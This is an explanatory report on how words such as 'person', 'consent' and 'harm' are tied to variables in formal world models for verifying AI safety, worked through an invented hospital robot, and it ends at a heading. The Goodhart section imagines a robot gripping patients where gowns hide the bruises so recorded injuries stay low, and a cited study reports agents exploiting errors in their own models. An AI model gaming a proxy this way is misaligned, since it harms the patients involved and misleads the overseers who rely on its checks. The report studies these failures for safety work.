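# Grounding words such as "person", "harm" and "consent" in the variables of a formal world model

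## What it means to tie a word to a world model

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets its specification. Chip designers use it routinely, and programmers use it to find bugs and security holes. Their specifications mostly concern things a computer already represents exactly, such as a register, a memory address or the order of two messages. Researchers now want the same kind of proof for AI systems that act among people, where the requirements contain words such as "person", "harm" and "consent". A machine cannot use such a word until someone ties it to the variables of a mathematical model. This tie is called the word's grounding. Two engineers who agree on the exact wording of a rule can still ground those words differently.

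### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of methods that share three components. The world model describes mathematically which states the world can be in and how an AI system's actions change them. The safety specification formally states which outcomes or behaviours are acceptable. The verifier proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or bounds the probability that it breaches it.

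Their appendix gives the exact types. Write S for the set of world states, A for the actions open to the system and O for the observations it can receive. A policy π picks an action, possibly at random, on the basis of past observations and actions. Then:

- the world model m takes a state and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over the next observation and the next state (a set, because the modellers may not know the odds well enough to commit to one distribution);
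- the specification ψ takes a policy and a world model, and returns a number between 0 and 1;
- the verifier V takes the same policy and world model, and computes or estimates that number.

The system passes if V(π, m) lies in a range that people have declared permissible.

A state in such a model assigns values to state variables, each of which tracks one quantity, such as an object's position or a contact force. Specifications seldom refer to these numbers and instead use predicates, which are conditions that are true or false of objects, states or histories. In the standard set-up for checking a finite model, a labelling function L connects predicates to states by assigning to each state the set of predicates that hold there. The predicates come from a signature, which is the declared list of types, predicates and named objects that a specification may use.

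*GinSign* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025), which presents a system for translating English instructions into logic, shows what happens without this link. Its example is an instruction to find a bookbag and then deliver it to shipping. Many translation systems turn this into ◇(prop₁ ∧ ◇prop₂), which means "at some point prop₁, and at that point or later prop₂". The formula has the right logical structure, but the robot's signature contains search, deliver, backpack and loading_dock, and no prop₁. The labelling function therefore gives prop₁ no value in any state, so a model checker cannot start checking the formula.

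Matching "bookbag" to backpack identifies the symbol for the word. It doesn't specify what must be true in the building for deliver(backpack, loading_dock) to hold, though that is a minor concern for bookbags.

### A hospital robot and its rule

Consider an invented robot that fetches supplies on a hospital ward and helps to lift patients. It works under one rule: "The robot must never touch a person who has not consented, and must never harm a person." Let r name the robot, and let the signature contain the predicates Person, Touch, Consent and Harm. The rule becomes

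□ ∀x [ Person(x) → ( (Touch(r, x) → Consent(x)) ∧ ¬Harm(r, x) ) ]

The box □ means "at every moment", ∀x "for every object x", the arrow "if … then", ∧ "and", and ¬ "not". The whole formula means that at every moment, for every object on the ward, if the object is a person, then the robot touches it only if it has consented, and the robot does not harm it.

In the formula, "never" covers every moment of operation. The ban on harm has no exception for people who agreed to it, because Consent appears only in the clause about touching. Anyone who can read the notation will agree on both points, and a computer can check that the brackets match.

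The meanings of the four predicates remain open. Does Person hold of a newborn in an incubator? Does Consent hold of a patient who agreed yesterday and is now asleep? Someone also has to decide how many arguments each predicate takes. Consent(x) takes only one, so it can express whether a patient has consented but not what the patient agreed to. An engineer who wants to include that has to give the predicate more arguments and rewrite the rule.

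### From the word to the sensor

"Touch" is the least philosophical of the four words, which makes it a good one to follow downwards.

Somebody must first decide which events Touch(r, x) covers. Candidates include the robot pushing a trolley against a patient's knee, its gripper closing on a loose sleeve, and a patient reaching out and taking hold of its arm. Sensible people can disagree about each case, and each set of answers is a different candidate grounding of the same word. The predicate's English name doesn't determine which one is correct. In 1976 the AI researcher Drew McDermott proposed a test, also discussed in Read the Sequences' *Truly Part of You*, in which a suggestive label is replaced with a meaningless symbol such as G1073 to see whether the program still looks impressive. If Touch is renamed G1073 throughout the robot's rule, every proof about the rule remains valid. To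 connect the symbol to the ward, people need an informal rule for recognising a touch, which software engineers call a designation.

Next the predicate needs state variables. Suppose the engineers decide that Touch(r, x) is true when the contact force between the robot's surface and x exceeds 0.5 newtons (an invented figure). The world model must then have a variable for contact force. If it tracks only positions, the engineers will probably substitute a distance, say under two centimetres (also invented). A gripper that passes one centimetre above a bare arm would then count as touching it, while a shove through a thick pillow would not. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore require a world model fine-grained enough to express the specification. In a real case, the engineers who designed automatic traffic signals in effect grounded "vehicle" in a quantity of metal. Smith (1985) points out in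 *The Limits of Correctness* that these signals detect waiting traffic with metal detectors under the road, and that bicycles often contain too little iron to trigger them.

Last, the robot has no direct access to the force, only to a sensor reading. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, replace the perfect labelling function with a noisy one, which returns a probability for each proposition instead of a yes or no. In their worked example an agent moves on a grid of 108 squares, two of which hold a coffee machine. Its coffee sensor has a sensitivity of 99% (it fires on 99% of the occasions when coffee is present) and a specificity of 99% (it stays silent on 99% of the others). The sensor fires. Bayes' rule gives the probability that coffee is really there:

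(0.99 × 2/108) ÷ (0.99 × 2/108 + 0.01 × 106/108) ≈ 0.65

So a sensor that most people would call excellent is wrong about a third of the time when it fires, because coffee is rare. Touching a patient is rarer still. If the robot does so in one reading in a thousand (an invented figure), the same arithmetic gives a probability of about 9% that an alarm indicates a real touch. Misses matter more for safety, and the sensor still misses one touch in every hundred.

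A learning system can make this worse by settling on behaviour that looks good only because the estimate is wrong. In the image-based experiments of *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (2022), agents trained by naive methods tended to exploit errors in their own model of which propositions were true, which led to task failure and unsafe behaviour.

A proof can account for some of these three sources of error better than others. The world model can include sensor noise, because m returns observations and states together. Engineers can specify a 1% miss rate, and the verifier can carry it through to the final bound. A badly chosen state variable is harder to catch, though a comparison with real contacts on the ward may expose it. The decision about the trolley is not represented in m, so a proof about m cannot check it.

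### Why a proof does not reveal a wrong grounding

The verifier takes a policy, a world model and a specification as inputs. Before it runs, engineers replace the word "touch" with a condition on forces, so the word itself is not an input.

Suppose the robot often nudges patients aside with its trolley. One candidate grounding of "touch" counts only contact with the robot's own surface, and under it the verifier returns a proof that the robot never touches anyone without consent. A wider grounding also counts contact with anything the robot is pushing, and under it the verifier returns a counterexample in which the trolley hits someone's knee. Both results are correct, and neither shows which grounding the hospital meant. At the extreme, a definition that made Person false of every object would make the whole formula automatically true, even for a robot that struck patients.

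In a 1985 paper for a symposium on accidental nuclear war, the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith argued that proof concerns the relation between a program and a model, and that no comparable theory covers the relation between the model and the world. He pictured the model as standing between the computer and the world. In his example, a program must split a number C into two factors, with the specification "A × B = C". A programmer proves the program correct, tries it on 14, and gets 1 and 14. The programmer then amends the specification to rule out 1, and the next version may return −1 and −14. On Smith's account, both programs satisfy their specifications, but neither specification expresses what the programmer wanted.

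Smith's large example is a real event. On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland signalled a massive Soviet missile attack because the rising moon was reflecting its radar. In this report's terms, the designers had grounded "missile" in a pattern of radar returns that the moon could also produce. Smith saw no reason to think that a proof of the software would have revealed the problem. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson took a similar position in a 2020 column, which the blogger egdaylight quotes. She wrote that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models", and in her judgement virtually all software accidents come from unsafe requirements.

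Smith conceded that trying to prove something is useful because it forces people to spell out their model, and they often notice mistakes as they do. The same applies to the ward, where an engineer who has to write down the force condition for Touch may well think of the trolley. But this depends on the engineer noticing, and the finished proof won't expose any further mistakes in the model.

A wrong grounding is also harder to detect in operation than a wrong world model. Dalrymple and colleagues show how to adjust a guarantee for model error. If a proof covers n steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, the guarantee holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For example, if ε is one in ten thousand and n is a thousand, that lower bound is about 90%. Monitors can also compare incoming observations with the model's predictions and raise an alarm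 when they diverge. Neither method would detect the grounding error in the trolley example. The model may predict the force on the patient's knee to the second decimal, and every observation may match, but the predicate Touch will still be false throughout, as its definition requires.

Engineers can sometimes avoid defining the difficult words. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016) suspect that it may be impossible to write formal specifications for components like the one that tells humans from other objects in a self-driving car. They suggest specifying the behaviour of the whole car instead, for example that it keeps a minimum distance from any object while moving, which requires no predicate for "human". This works when the same treatment suits people and things. It suits the hospital robot badly, because the robot must pick up trays without asking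 but must not pick up patients without asking. The hospital could protect people without naming them by forbidding the robot to press on anything with more than a few newtons, but then the robot could not lift anyone.

### What the framework's authors concede

Dalrymple and colleagues call "harm" a vague predicate because people dispute whether someone has come to harm in edge cases. Engineers can often find a proxy that is easier to define and measure, but by Goodhart's law, a proxy that tracks people's judgements well in normal conditions may stop tracking them once a system optimises against it. Suppose the hospital grounds Harm(r, x) in an injury that a nurse records within 24 hours. With human porters, the record is probably a decent guide to harm. A robot trained for speed and few recorded injuries might end up gripping patients where their gowns hide the bruises, and the verifier would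 find no violation. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that a specification may need to be highly accurate, especially for systems with strong planning abilities.

A safety specification in this sense is bounded, so a system can satisfy it completely, and the specification itself then creates no further optimisation pressure. But the robot still has deliveries to make, and an optimiser would still favour any shortcut that saves time without making Harm true, so the exact boundary of the predicate still matters.

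The same paper ranks ways of producing a specification on a scale from Level 0, no specification, to Level 7, a complete encoding of everything humans might want in every context. The ranking reflects how much safety each approach would give if it succeeded, which is a different thing from how likely it is to succeed. Levels 2 to 6 differ largely in who or what supplies the grounding. Applied to the robot, they look like this:

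- At Level 2 the rule stays in English and an opaque AI system interprets it. Some grounding of "person" exists inside that system, but nobody has written it down.
- At Level 3 engineers write a limited property by hand, one that is fairly easy to express formally, such as a cap on contact force.
- At Level 4 the formula above stays in logic, while trained networks decide which physical states count as Person or Harm.
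- At Level 5 an AI system assembles the specification from parts, and humans audit all of them.
- At Level 6 people write the comprehensive version by hand, definitions included, with substantial effort.

Level 4 is tempting for words like these because nobody has to write a formula for "person", but the proof then applies to whatever the network labels a person. Such learned predicates make the top-level rule easy to read but leave its most disputed terms uninterpreted. Levels 5 and 6 keep the definitions where people can inspect them, which assumes that people can write or recognise a good definition of "harm". The paper's appendix includes a candidate definition, presented as just a starting point.

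Tying words to a world model becomes more important as proofs become easier to produce. In *lf-lean*, a company report from Theorem Labs, AI models produced verified translations of 97% of the 1,276 statements in a logic textbook on their own, and finished the set after people had solved six very hard ones in about two days of work. The company estimates that humans alone would have needed three person-months for the translation and two and a half person-years for the verification. Its software also generated the correctness specifications automatically, with no human judgement about what "correct" meant in each case, because a translation can be checked against its original. A specification for "harm" can't be generated that way, because the only original to check it against is people's scattered and partly conflicting judgements.

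Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a programme on these ideas called Safeguarded AI. According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the agency stopped selecting a team to develop specialised AI for the programme because general models were improving faster than it had expected, and decided to broaden its mathematical toolkit instead. According to Ammann's revised programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), £18 million moved to the tooling, and the programme now concentrates on societal resilience because timely international agreement to run powerful AI only behind a verifying "gatekeeper" has become less likely.

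Ammann writes in the thesis that as proof search scales up, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which humans must therefore examine carefully. The programme is therefore funding tools that help people write specifications and find edge cases and hidden assumptions in them, along with research on how the people a specification affects can have a say in it. For the hospital robot, the trolley and the knee would be a useful edge case to show a nurse.

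## How to write down what each word refers to

A nurse can object to the trolley case only if somebody has written down what Touch covers. Software engineers have had to write such things down for decades, because a program that controls a lift or a warehouse also depends on words about the world outside the computer. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson set out a method in "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering" (1997). Zave writes that the paper shows the environment, meaning the world around the machine, to be "the only thing" that matters in requirements. So the hospital's predicates should refer to patients and trolleys, and not to the robot's software. Combined with later work on robots and cars, the method comes down to five steps:

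1. List the content words of the rule.
2. Decide whether each word names a kind of object, an event, a relation or something that depends on history.
3. List the variables that the world model contains.
4. Write a designation for each basic predicate and a definition for each derived one.
5. Record the cases that remain undecided.

### Sorting the words and listing the variables

The content words in the robot's rule are "robot", "touch", "person", "consented" and "harm". Its other words have already become logical symbols. "Robot" names a single object, r, and "person" names a kind of object. "Touch" names a relation between two objects at a moment, but an engineer who needs to record the location and force of each touch could treat it as an event with those properties.

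"Has consented" depends on history. Two patients can be in the same physical state, lying in the same position with the same force on their arms, when only one of them agreed to a lift an hour ago. The world model therefore needs a variable that records past events, such as a log of agreements. Defining "harm" requires comparing how the person fares with how they would otherwise have fared.

In *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (2026), Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues list the variables before anyone writes a rule. For their example, a home robot for people with mild cognitive and physical impairments, they record what the robot can detect and do as events, such as HumanOnFloor, and as measures that it can read when needed, such as humanAssents. In the rule language they use, a measure can hold a yes or no, a number or a value on a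 scale (*Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems*, 2026).

Suppose the hospital robot's world model tracks the position and shape of every object, the force at every point of contact, what the robot is holding or pushing, and the entries in each patient's electronic record. It has no variable for pain or for what a patient wants. It's better to find this out before writing a formula that needs either variable.

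### Designations

Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, gives this example of a designation, with the formal term on the left and its recognition rule on the right:

Mother(x, y) ≅ x is the genetic mother of y

If Jackson had written "x is the mother of y", readers would not know whether to include stepmothers and adoptive mothers. "Natural mother" would leave it unclear how to treat surrogacy. Even "genetic mother" could fail if a child could inherit genes from several mothers. Jackson accepts that there will always be hard cases, and requires only that the rule be good enough for the system's surroundings while the system is in use. For example, "b is a bird" may be good enough for a children's zoo but not for a study of evolution.

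Some everyday nouns make poor basic terms. Jackson's example is "flight" in an airline's system, where it is unclear whether a cancelled flight is a flight, or whether two planes can fly one flight between them. He instead designates planes, take-offs and landings, which people can tell apart reliably. He then uses these to define a trip as a take-off and a later landing by the same plane, with no other landing in between.

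"Consent" resembles "flight" in this respect. Nurses speak of "the consent" as if it were a thing, but it is hard to say whether one consent covers two lifts, or whether it survives a change of shift. The engineers can borrow the structure of Jackson's trip. They designate two events, Agree and Withdraw, and define consent from them:

Consent(x, a, t) := there is an earlier time t₁ at which Agree(x, a, t₁) holds, and no time t₂ after t₁ and up to t at which Withdraw(x, a, t₂) holds

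In words, x has consented to action a at time t if x agreed to it earlier and has not withdrawn since. Someone still has to decide whether Agree stands for a state of mind, a spoken yes or an entry in the record. They also have to decide whether consent should expire, because under this formula a yes from three years ago still counts.

Entries also have to be clear to people who did not write them. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a tool that translates plain text into logic and checks it against a company's rules. According to AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy best practices*, variable descriptions are the main factor in the tool's translation accuracy. Each description should cover what the variable represents, its unit or format, the other words people use for it, and its edge cases. AWS rejects "How long the employee has worked" as too vague. Its replacement specifies complete months of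 continuous employment, converts years to months and sets new hires to zero. AWS also warns against having two variables for nearly the same idea, because the tool has no way to determine which one to use. A hospital dictionary with both Touch and PhysicalContact could confuse staff in the same way.

Chouai, Okumus and Kugele (2026), in *Grounding Vision-Language Models in Driving Semantics*, built a large dictionary of this kind for traffic. Every predicate has an explicit rule, a time window and fixed thresholds, and they store each result with the evidence and rule behind it. For example, crossesInFrontOf requires the forward paths of two road users to meet at a point within ten metres of both. They chose ten metres after trying five, ten and fifteen on separate scenarios. They applied the same definitions to two datasets that store their data differently, and compared the results with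 hand-assigned labels for 200 scenarios from each. The F1 scores, which penalise both missed cases and false alarms, were 0.94 and 0.93 out of 1.

That is good evidence that written definitions can work across data sources, at least for relations such as overtaking. But Chouai and colleagues kept a predicate only if they could compute it from measurable or reconstructable evidence, and "consent" and "harm" would probably have failed that test.

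### Why definitions have to stop somewhere

*Terminology*, a University of Waterloo course page that takes its wording from "Four Dark Corners", describes a definition as a formal description "using other defined or designated terms". Jackson treats definitions as abbreviations. In his kinship example, the only basic terms are "male", "female" and "parent", and a reader can replace "mother" with "female parent" wherever it occurs.

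If an engineer distrusts informal rules and insists on a formal definition for every predicate, each definition brings in further predicates that need definitions too. For example, the engineer may define touch as a condition on contact force, but then contact force needs a definition. This chain may go on forever. It may also loop back, as when someone defines harm through injury and injury through harm, so a reader who expands the definitions never finishes. Otherwise, it stops at a predicate that has no formal definition, and people need ordinary words to know what that predicate stands for.

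Even with axioms, we still need words to explain what a symbol refers to. An axiom can require that nobody is their own parent, but nobody is taller than themselves either, so "is taller than" also satisfies the axiom. More axioms only reduce the number of relations that fit. Van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines* compares a designation to an interpretation in logic, which assigns each symbol its meaning, except that a designation's objects must come from the real problem rather than any convenient set.

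So an engineer can choose where the chain stops, and should stop it at terms that people recognise reliably. Jackson's reason is that a conclusion about the world can't be more accurate than the designations it relies on.

It can also be unclear whether a formula is a definition or a factual claim. Leite (2025), in *A Never-Ending Story*, reproduces a dialogue from "Four Dark Corners" in which Able writes a formula implying that anyone enrolled in a course is a student. Baker doubts that only students enrol, and Able replies that this is what "student" means. Baker had read the formula as a claim that could be false, while Able was using it to define "student".

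The hospital could have the same argument over the statement "the robot touches x exactly when the force between them exceeds 0.5 newtons". No observation can refute this statement if it defines Touch. But if Touch has its own designation, a nurse can refute it by pointing to a gripper that brushes a patient's cheek with less force than that. Jackson warns that readers without designations tend to adjust their idea of a word to fit each statement they meet, so false statements go unchallenged. Every formula in the dictionary should therefore be marked as a definition or a claim.

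### Wide and narrow groundings

When a word has several candidate groundings, it's natural to pick the cautious one. Which one is cautious depends on the word's place in the rule. Take "if the robot touches a person, that person has consented", leaving out the extra arguments of Consent for brevity:

∀x [ (Person(x) ∧ Touch(r, x)) → Consent(x) ]

Widening Person, perhaps to include a patient who died an hour ago, makes the rule cover more objects, and narrowing Consent, perhaps to require a signature, makes it permit fewer touches. Both changes make the rule stricter, so a robot that obeys the stricter version also obeys the original. Widening a predicate in the "if" part of a rule makes the rule stricter, while widening one in the "then" part makes it looser. A "not" reverses the effect, so widening Harm makes "must never harm" stricter.

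Now the hospital adds a duty, "bring medicine to every person who has consented":

∀x [ (Person(x) ∧ Consent(x)) → ◇Brought(r, x) ]

In the medicine rule, Consent has moved to the "if" part. Under the signature grounding, a patient with a broken wrist who says yes aloud does not count as having consented, so the robot can leave the medicine in the cupboard and the verifier will still prove that it complied. The narrow grounding that protected patients from unwanted touching now permits neglect. A wide grounding would fix the medicine rule but weaken the rule on touching.

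One of the sample rules in Calinescu and colleagues gives the wrong result when read literally. When the home robot detects a person on the floor, it must call emergency support within four minutes, unless the person does not assent, in which case it must not call during that time. They intend the exception to respect the user's autonomy. But an unconscious person does not assent to anything, so the robot must hold back the call when the person needs it most. In their analysis, they classify the rule as over-restrictive, meaning that it forbids desirable behaviour, and also find that it can block a call that a smoke alarm requires. They call the opposite fault, a failure to prevent undesirable behaviour, insufficiency.

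### "Certainly" and "possibly"

The remedy is to split the word into two predicates. CertConsent holds only in cases that everyone accepts as consent, and PossConsent holds in every case that someone could reasonably count. The undecided cases are those in which PossConsent holds and CertConsent does not. Each rule then uses the version that makes it stricter:

- ∀x [ (PossPerson(x) ∧ PossTouch(r, x)) → CertConsent(x) ]
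- ∀x [ (PossPerson(x) ∧ PossConsent(x)) → ◇CertBrought(r, x) ]

A robot that obeys the split rules also obeys the original rules under any meanings people later agree on, as long as each word's meaning includes all its certain cases and nothing beyond its possible ones. If the robot touched someone who is a person under the agreed meaning, they were possibly a person, so the split rule required certain consent, which is also consent under the agreed meaning. The same argument applies to medicine.

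The emergency rule also improves if the robot withholds the call only when PossAssent is false, meaning the person has certainly not assented. A silent person on the floor may have assented, so PossAssent is true and the robot calls.

A drawback of the split is that the robot must treat every doubtful case in the most demanding way. A training mannequin that is possibly a person would need to give consent before the robot could move it. Rules can also conflict, as when the robot must give medicine to a patient who has possibly consented but must not touch that patient. It can obey both rules by leaving tablets on the bedside table, but not if the medicine is a skin patch that it has to apply. The verifier would then find that no behaviour satisfies the whole specification, and a person would have to decide the case.

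A case is undecided if nobody has decided whether a nod counts as agreement, and unknown if a nod counts but the patient was out of the robot's view. A better camera would help only with the second. The two predicates can represent both kinds of doubt, but the dictionary should record them separately because different people have to resolve them.

Leaving a value blank is risky because software often treats a blank as "false". In the scheme of Chouai and colleagues, for example, a predicate is 1 when its rule is true and 0 otherwise. Treating a blank as false would be cautious for Consent in the touching rule but dangerous for Person, because the robot could handle anything it failed to recognise.

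Another option is to grade each case. Assadi and Inverardi (2026), in *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, consider a care robot that must not open the curtains while its user is undressed. In their example, a user sets a threshold of 0.8 and scores types of clothing by how much they count towards being dressed: 1 for a dress, 0.8 for sleepwear, 0.5 for trousers or a skirt, and 0.4 for a shirt. A shirt and trousers add up to 0.9, so the wearer counts as dressed. One sock and a hat reach only 0.23, on slightly different scores, so the wearer counts as undressed.

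This lets the grounding reflect a user's own standards, which is an advantage for a word like "dressed". But the robot still has to either open the curtains or leave them closed, so a threshold has to turn the grades into a yes or no, and someone has to justify setting it at 0.8. Engineers could instead set two thresholds and get both "certainly dressed" and "possibly dressed" from the same scores.

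### When the model has no suitable variable

The robot's world model represents record entries but not agreement itself. Engineers can extend the model, use a proxy for agreement and state how the two differ, or narrow the claim.

Calinescu and colleagues' robot could already detect a fall and call for help. After consulting ethical frameworks for AI, they added the variable humanAssents to its model. A machine must also be able to sense what a new variable describes. Jackson imagines a customer who wants a lift to cancel a request if the passenger who made it gets out early. The rule is easy to write in logic, but ordinary lift buttons and floor sensors cannot identify individual passengers, so the customer would need different equipment. New sensors can cause problems too, as a bedside camera would for privacy. If no combination of capabilities and rules works, Calinescu and colleagues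 regard stopping the project as a valid outcome.

The second response is to use a proxy. Jackson attributes part of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant to a proxy that nobody had labelled as one. A panel light indicated that a valve was shut when it was open, because the light showed whether current was flowing in the electromagnet that moved the valve. Jackson thinks the mistake was easy to make because "valve shut" had no explicit designation.

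Stating the gap means writing the link between proxy and target as a claim that could be false. In Jackson's warehouse example, expected stock is defined as recorded deliveries minus recorded removals, while actual stock is what someone would count on the shelves. The claim that the two are equal implies, among other things, that nobody steals. On the ward, RecordedConsent can be computed from the record entries, and the claim is that it matches Consent. That claim fails whenever a patient withdraws consent and nobody records it.

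An unrecorded withdrawal of consent makes the proxy too wide, which undermines the touching rule. If an agreement goes unrecorded, the proxy is too narrow, and this undermines the medicine rule. A hospital that reliably records withdrawals but not agreements therefore has a usable proxy for the touching rule but a poor one for the medicine rule.

Van Lamsweerde describes looking for such gaps by negating the claimed link and searching for circumstances that would make the negation true. His example is a car that releases its handbrake when the driver wants to set off. The machine cannot sense what the driver wants, so the engineers use rising engine speed instead. But air conditioning also raises the engine speed, so on a hot day the brake could release by itself. The engineers could exclude that cause explicitly or give the driver a button. He also cites the Airbus A320 accident at Warsaw,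 which may have involved the hidden assumption that a plane's wheels turn exactly when it is moving along the runway, even though they may not turn on a wet one.

Proxies for vague words add numbers that the original rule did not contain. *Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles using Assertion Checking* (Harper, Chance and colleagues, 2021) translates parts of Britain's Highway Code into automatic checks. The code tells drivers not to get "too close" to a vehicle they mean to overtake, but it gives no distance. Harper and colleagues chose the distance a car covers while its driver reacts and brakes, which by their formula is about 71 metres at 60 miles an hour. Their choice is defensible, but many competent drivers would probably fail the check.

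Harper and colleagues also had to deal with intentions, which an outside observer cannot measure. They suggest assuming the worst case, for instance that a car will overtake in a slow, relaxed way that needs a long clear road. The check then reports violations in some manoeuvres that were safe, but the direction of the error is known. *Driving, Fast or Slow?* (2026), a paper on predicting how traffic moves, contains instructions for a checker that reviews translated rules. Some rules depend on things its predicates cannot express, such as turn signals or what a pedestrian intends, and the instructions tell the checker to prefer accepting a "rough-but-correct program" over another attempt. A safety proof that relies on such a program needs a note of what the translation left out.

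If neither a new variable nor a proxy will do, the engineers can make a weaker claim. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) describes developers who restrict automated cars to certain stretches of motorway in limited weather, or to mapped areas of a city, and so give up some of the intended function. Harper and colleagues left out the parts of the Highway Code that concern a driver's internal decisions. The hospital could promise only that its robot never touches anyone whose record lacks an agreement. A verifier can check that promise, but nobody should present it to patients as the original rule.

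### The robot's dictionary

A first dictionary for the hospital robot fits on a page. Its choices and figures are all invented, and the entries for Person, Agree and Harm are placeholders.

| Predicate | What it names | Designation or definition | Undecided cases and known gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact(y, x) | Relation | Designation: y presses on x with more than 0.5 newtons | Misses light strokes that a patient can feel |
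| Pushes(r, y) | Relation | Designation: the robot is moving y by pressing on it | A trolley that rolls on after the robot lets go |
| Touch(r, x) | Relation | Definition: Contact(r, x) holds, unless x moved against a robot at rest | Possible only: contact through an object the robot pushes; a grip on loose clothing |
| Person(x) | Kind of object | Designation: x is a living human being | A patient whose death no doctor has yet confirmed |
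| Agree(x, a, t), Withdraw(x, a, t) | Events | Designation: x gives or takes back permission for action a at time t | Nods; a relative's agreement. The robot sees only record entries |
| Consent(x, a, t) | Depends on history | Definition: an earlier Agree with no Withdraw since | No expiry date |
| Harm(r, x) | Comparison | Designation: x is worse off because of what the robot did | Worse off than what, and by how much. No variable for pain |

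With "touch" as the name of the action that needs permission and t as the current time, the rule becomes:

□ ∀x [ PossPerson(x) → ( (PossTouch(r, x) → CertConsent(x, touch, t)) ∧ ¬PossHarm(r, x) ) ]

The exception in the entry for Touch comes from trying to use the rule. If the entry counted a patient taking hold of a stationary robot as even a possible case of touching, the robot could break the rule without moving, and no design could prevent it.

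The trolley case is still undecided, so it counts as a possible touch. The verifier's counterexample now traces back to a line in the table that a nurse can read and change.

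## Person: which objects the rule protects

The hospital's dictionary designates a person as a living human being. One of Dalrymple and colleagues' example specifications is that an AI system never takes an action that may plausibly harm a human. They discuss the need to define "harm" and causation formally, but not "human", which they seem to take for granted. People rarely disagree about who is human, but the robot has to tell people from pillows, mannequins and faces on screens. Engineers could have it do so in several ways that give different answers on an ordinary ward.

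### Five candidate groundings

Any of these conditions could serve as Person(x):

- A detector's class label: a trained network labels x "person". The world model needs the camera image, the position of x in it and the network's score.
- A tracked object with a history: the robot has followed x over time, and x has looked or moved like a person. The model needs a lasting identity for each object, plus its earlier positions and labels.
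- A living human organism: x is human and alive. The model needs variables for species and for signs of life such as breathing.
- A legal person: the law lets x hold rights and duties. The model needs entries from official registers and a link from each entry to a body, if there is one.
- An agent or bounded system: x pursues goals of its own, or a boundary such as skin separates its inside from its outside. The model needs variables for goals, or for what crosses the boundary.

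All five candidate groundings give the same result for a nurse standing in a well-lit corridor. The following are distinguishing cases, situations where two candidate groundings give different results.

| Case | Detector label | Tracked object | Living human | Legal person | Agent or bounded system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient under a blanket | Often no | Yes, if the robot saw the patient earlier | Yes | Yes | Yes, but an unconscious patient may fail a test of agency |
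| Body in the mortuary | Often yes, if uncovered | Yes, if the history carries over | No | No | No |
| Training mannequin | Often yes | Often yes | No | No | No |
| Caller on a screen | Yes, for the picture | Yes, for the picture | Yes, for the caller | Yes, for the caller | Yes, for the caller |
| Company | No | No | No | Yes | Arguably |
| AI system | No | No | No | No, by statute in three US states | Arguably |

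The video caller is a hard case because only their image is on the ward. A robot that brushes against the screen hasn't touched anyone, so the touching clause needs to cover only bodies within reach. The harm clause has to cover people farther away. If the caller is a patient seeking urgent advice, a robot that unplugs the screen may harm them even though they are in another building. A world model that contains only the objects on the ward can't represent that harm.

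A separate rule about handling the dead would be a better way to respect the body in the mortuary than widening Person to include it. A body can't consent, so the robot could never move one if Person covered the dead. The hospital would still need a definition of death, which medicine has revised before.

A test of agency may exclude patients under anaesthetic, who depend on the rule most, and include other robots. It may also include the robot r itself. The formula covers every object x, including r, so r would then need its own consent before folding its arm against its side. A boundary test protects the anaesthetised patient, but it also protects a cat and arguably a pot plant. That breadth may suit proposals that define harm as the breach of a boundary.

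If nobody chooses a grounding and an AI system interprets the English word, the result depends on how that system categorizes things. Michael, Botha and Tenney (2020), in *Asking without Telling*, looked for such categories inside two early language models, ELMo and BERT. They trained a small classifier to separate phrases that name entities, such as people, places and dates, from other phrases, and let it sort the entities into up to 32 groups without specifying what the groups should be. Without anyone having decided it, people formed a clear group in ELMo but were grouped with countries and nationalities in BERT. Both models are long out of date, and a model that groups people with countries internally can still tell them apart when asked.

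### Companies and AI systems

Lawyers call human beings natural persons. They also recognise other legal persons, such as companies, which can own property, make contracts and sue. If the hospital robot's rule used this wider category, the touching clause would hardly change, because a company has no skin to touch. But the dictionary designates harm as being worse off because of what the robot did, so the verifier would report a violation if the robot wasted fewer gloves and left the glove supplier worse off. Restricting Person to natural persons avoids this.

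The US states of Idaho, North Dakota and Utah enacted laws against legal personhood for AI systems in 2022, 2023 and 2024 respectively, according to Tony Rost's essay *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026). Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a bill on AI personhood by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. As of 29 June 2026, bills were pending in Ohio, Tennessee, South Carolina, Washington and Missouri, and the Nonhuman Rights Project was challenging Utah's law in court on separation-of-powers grounds.

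Idaho's law denies personhood to animals, inanimate objects and parts of the environment as well as AI, and Utah's adds land, plants, weather and atmospheric gases, according to *Legal Personhood of Potential People*. Ohio's bill is specifically about AI and would bar AI systems from marrying, owning property, leading a business or bearing liability (Strohacker, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*, 2025). The bill's definition of AI includes software that can simulate humanlike functions such as learning or problem solving (Ohio General Assembly, *H. B. No. 469*), so it would probably include the hospital robot.

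Cody Maynard, who sponsored Oklahoma's bill to deny AI personhood, told a reporter that AI should have no more rights than a hammer, according to Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*. His bill is also meant to stop companies blaming accidents on their software. Rost accepts that concern but objects that none of the state measures expires, provides for scientific review or distinguishes today's systems from later ones. Rost suggests a ten-year limit, or a compulsory review if a body such as the National Academies finds that the science has materially changed.

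These statutes determine who can hold rights and who pays for an accident, but the hospital's rule concerns who needs protection from its robot. Animals aren't legal persons in Idaho, but a hospital there could still forbid its robot to run over a guide dog. A separate rule would be better for this, because the touching clause requires consent, which a dog can't give.

### The Tempe crash

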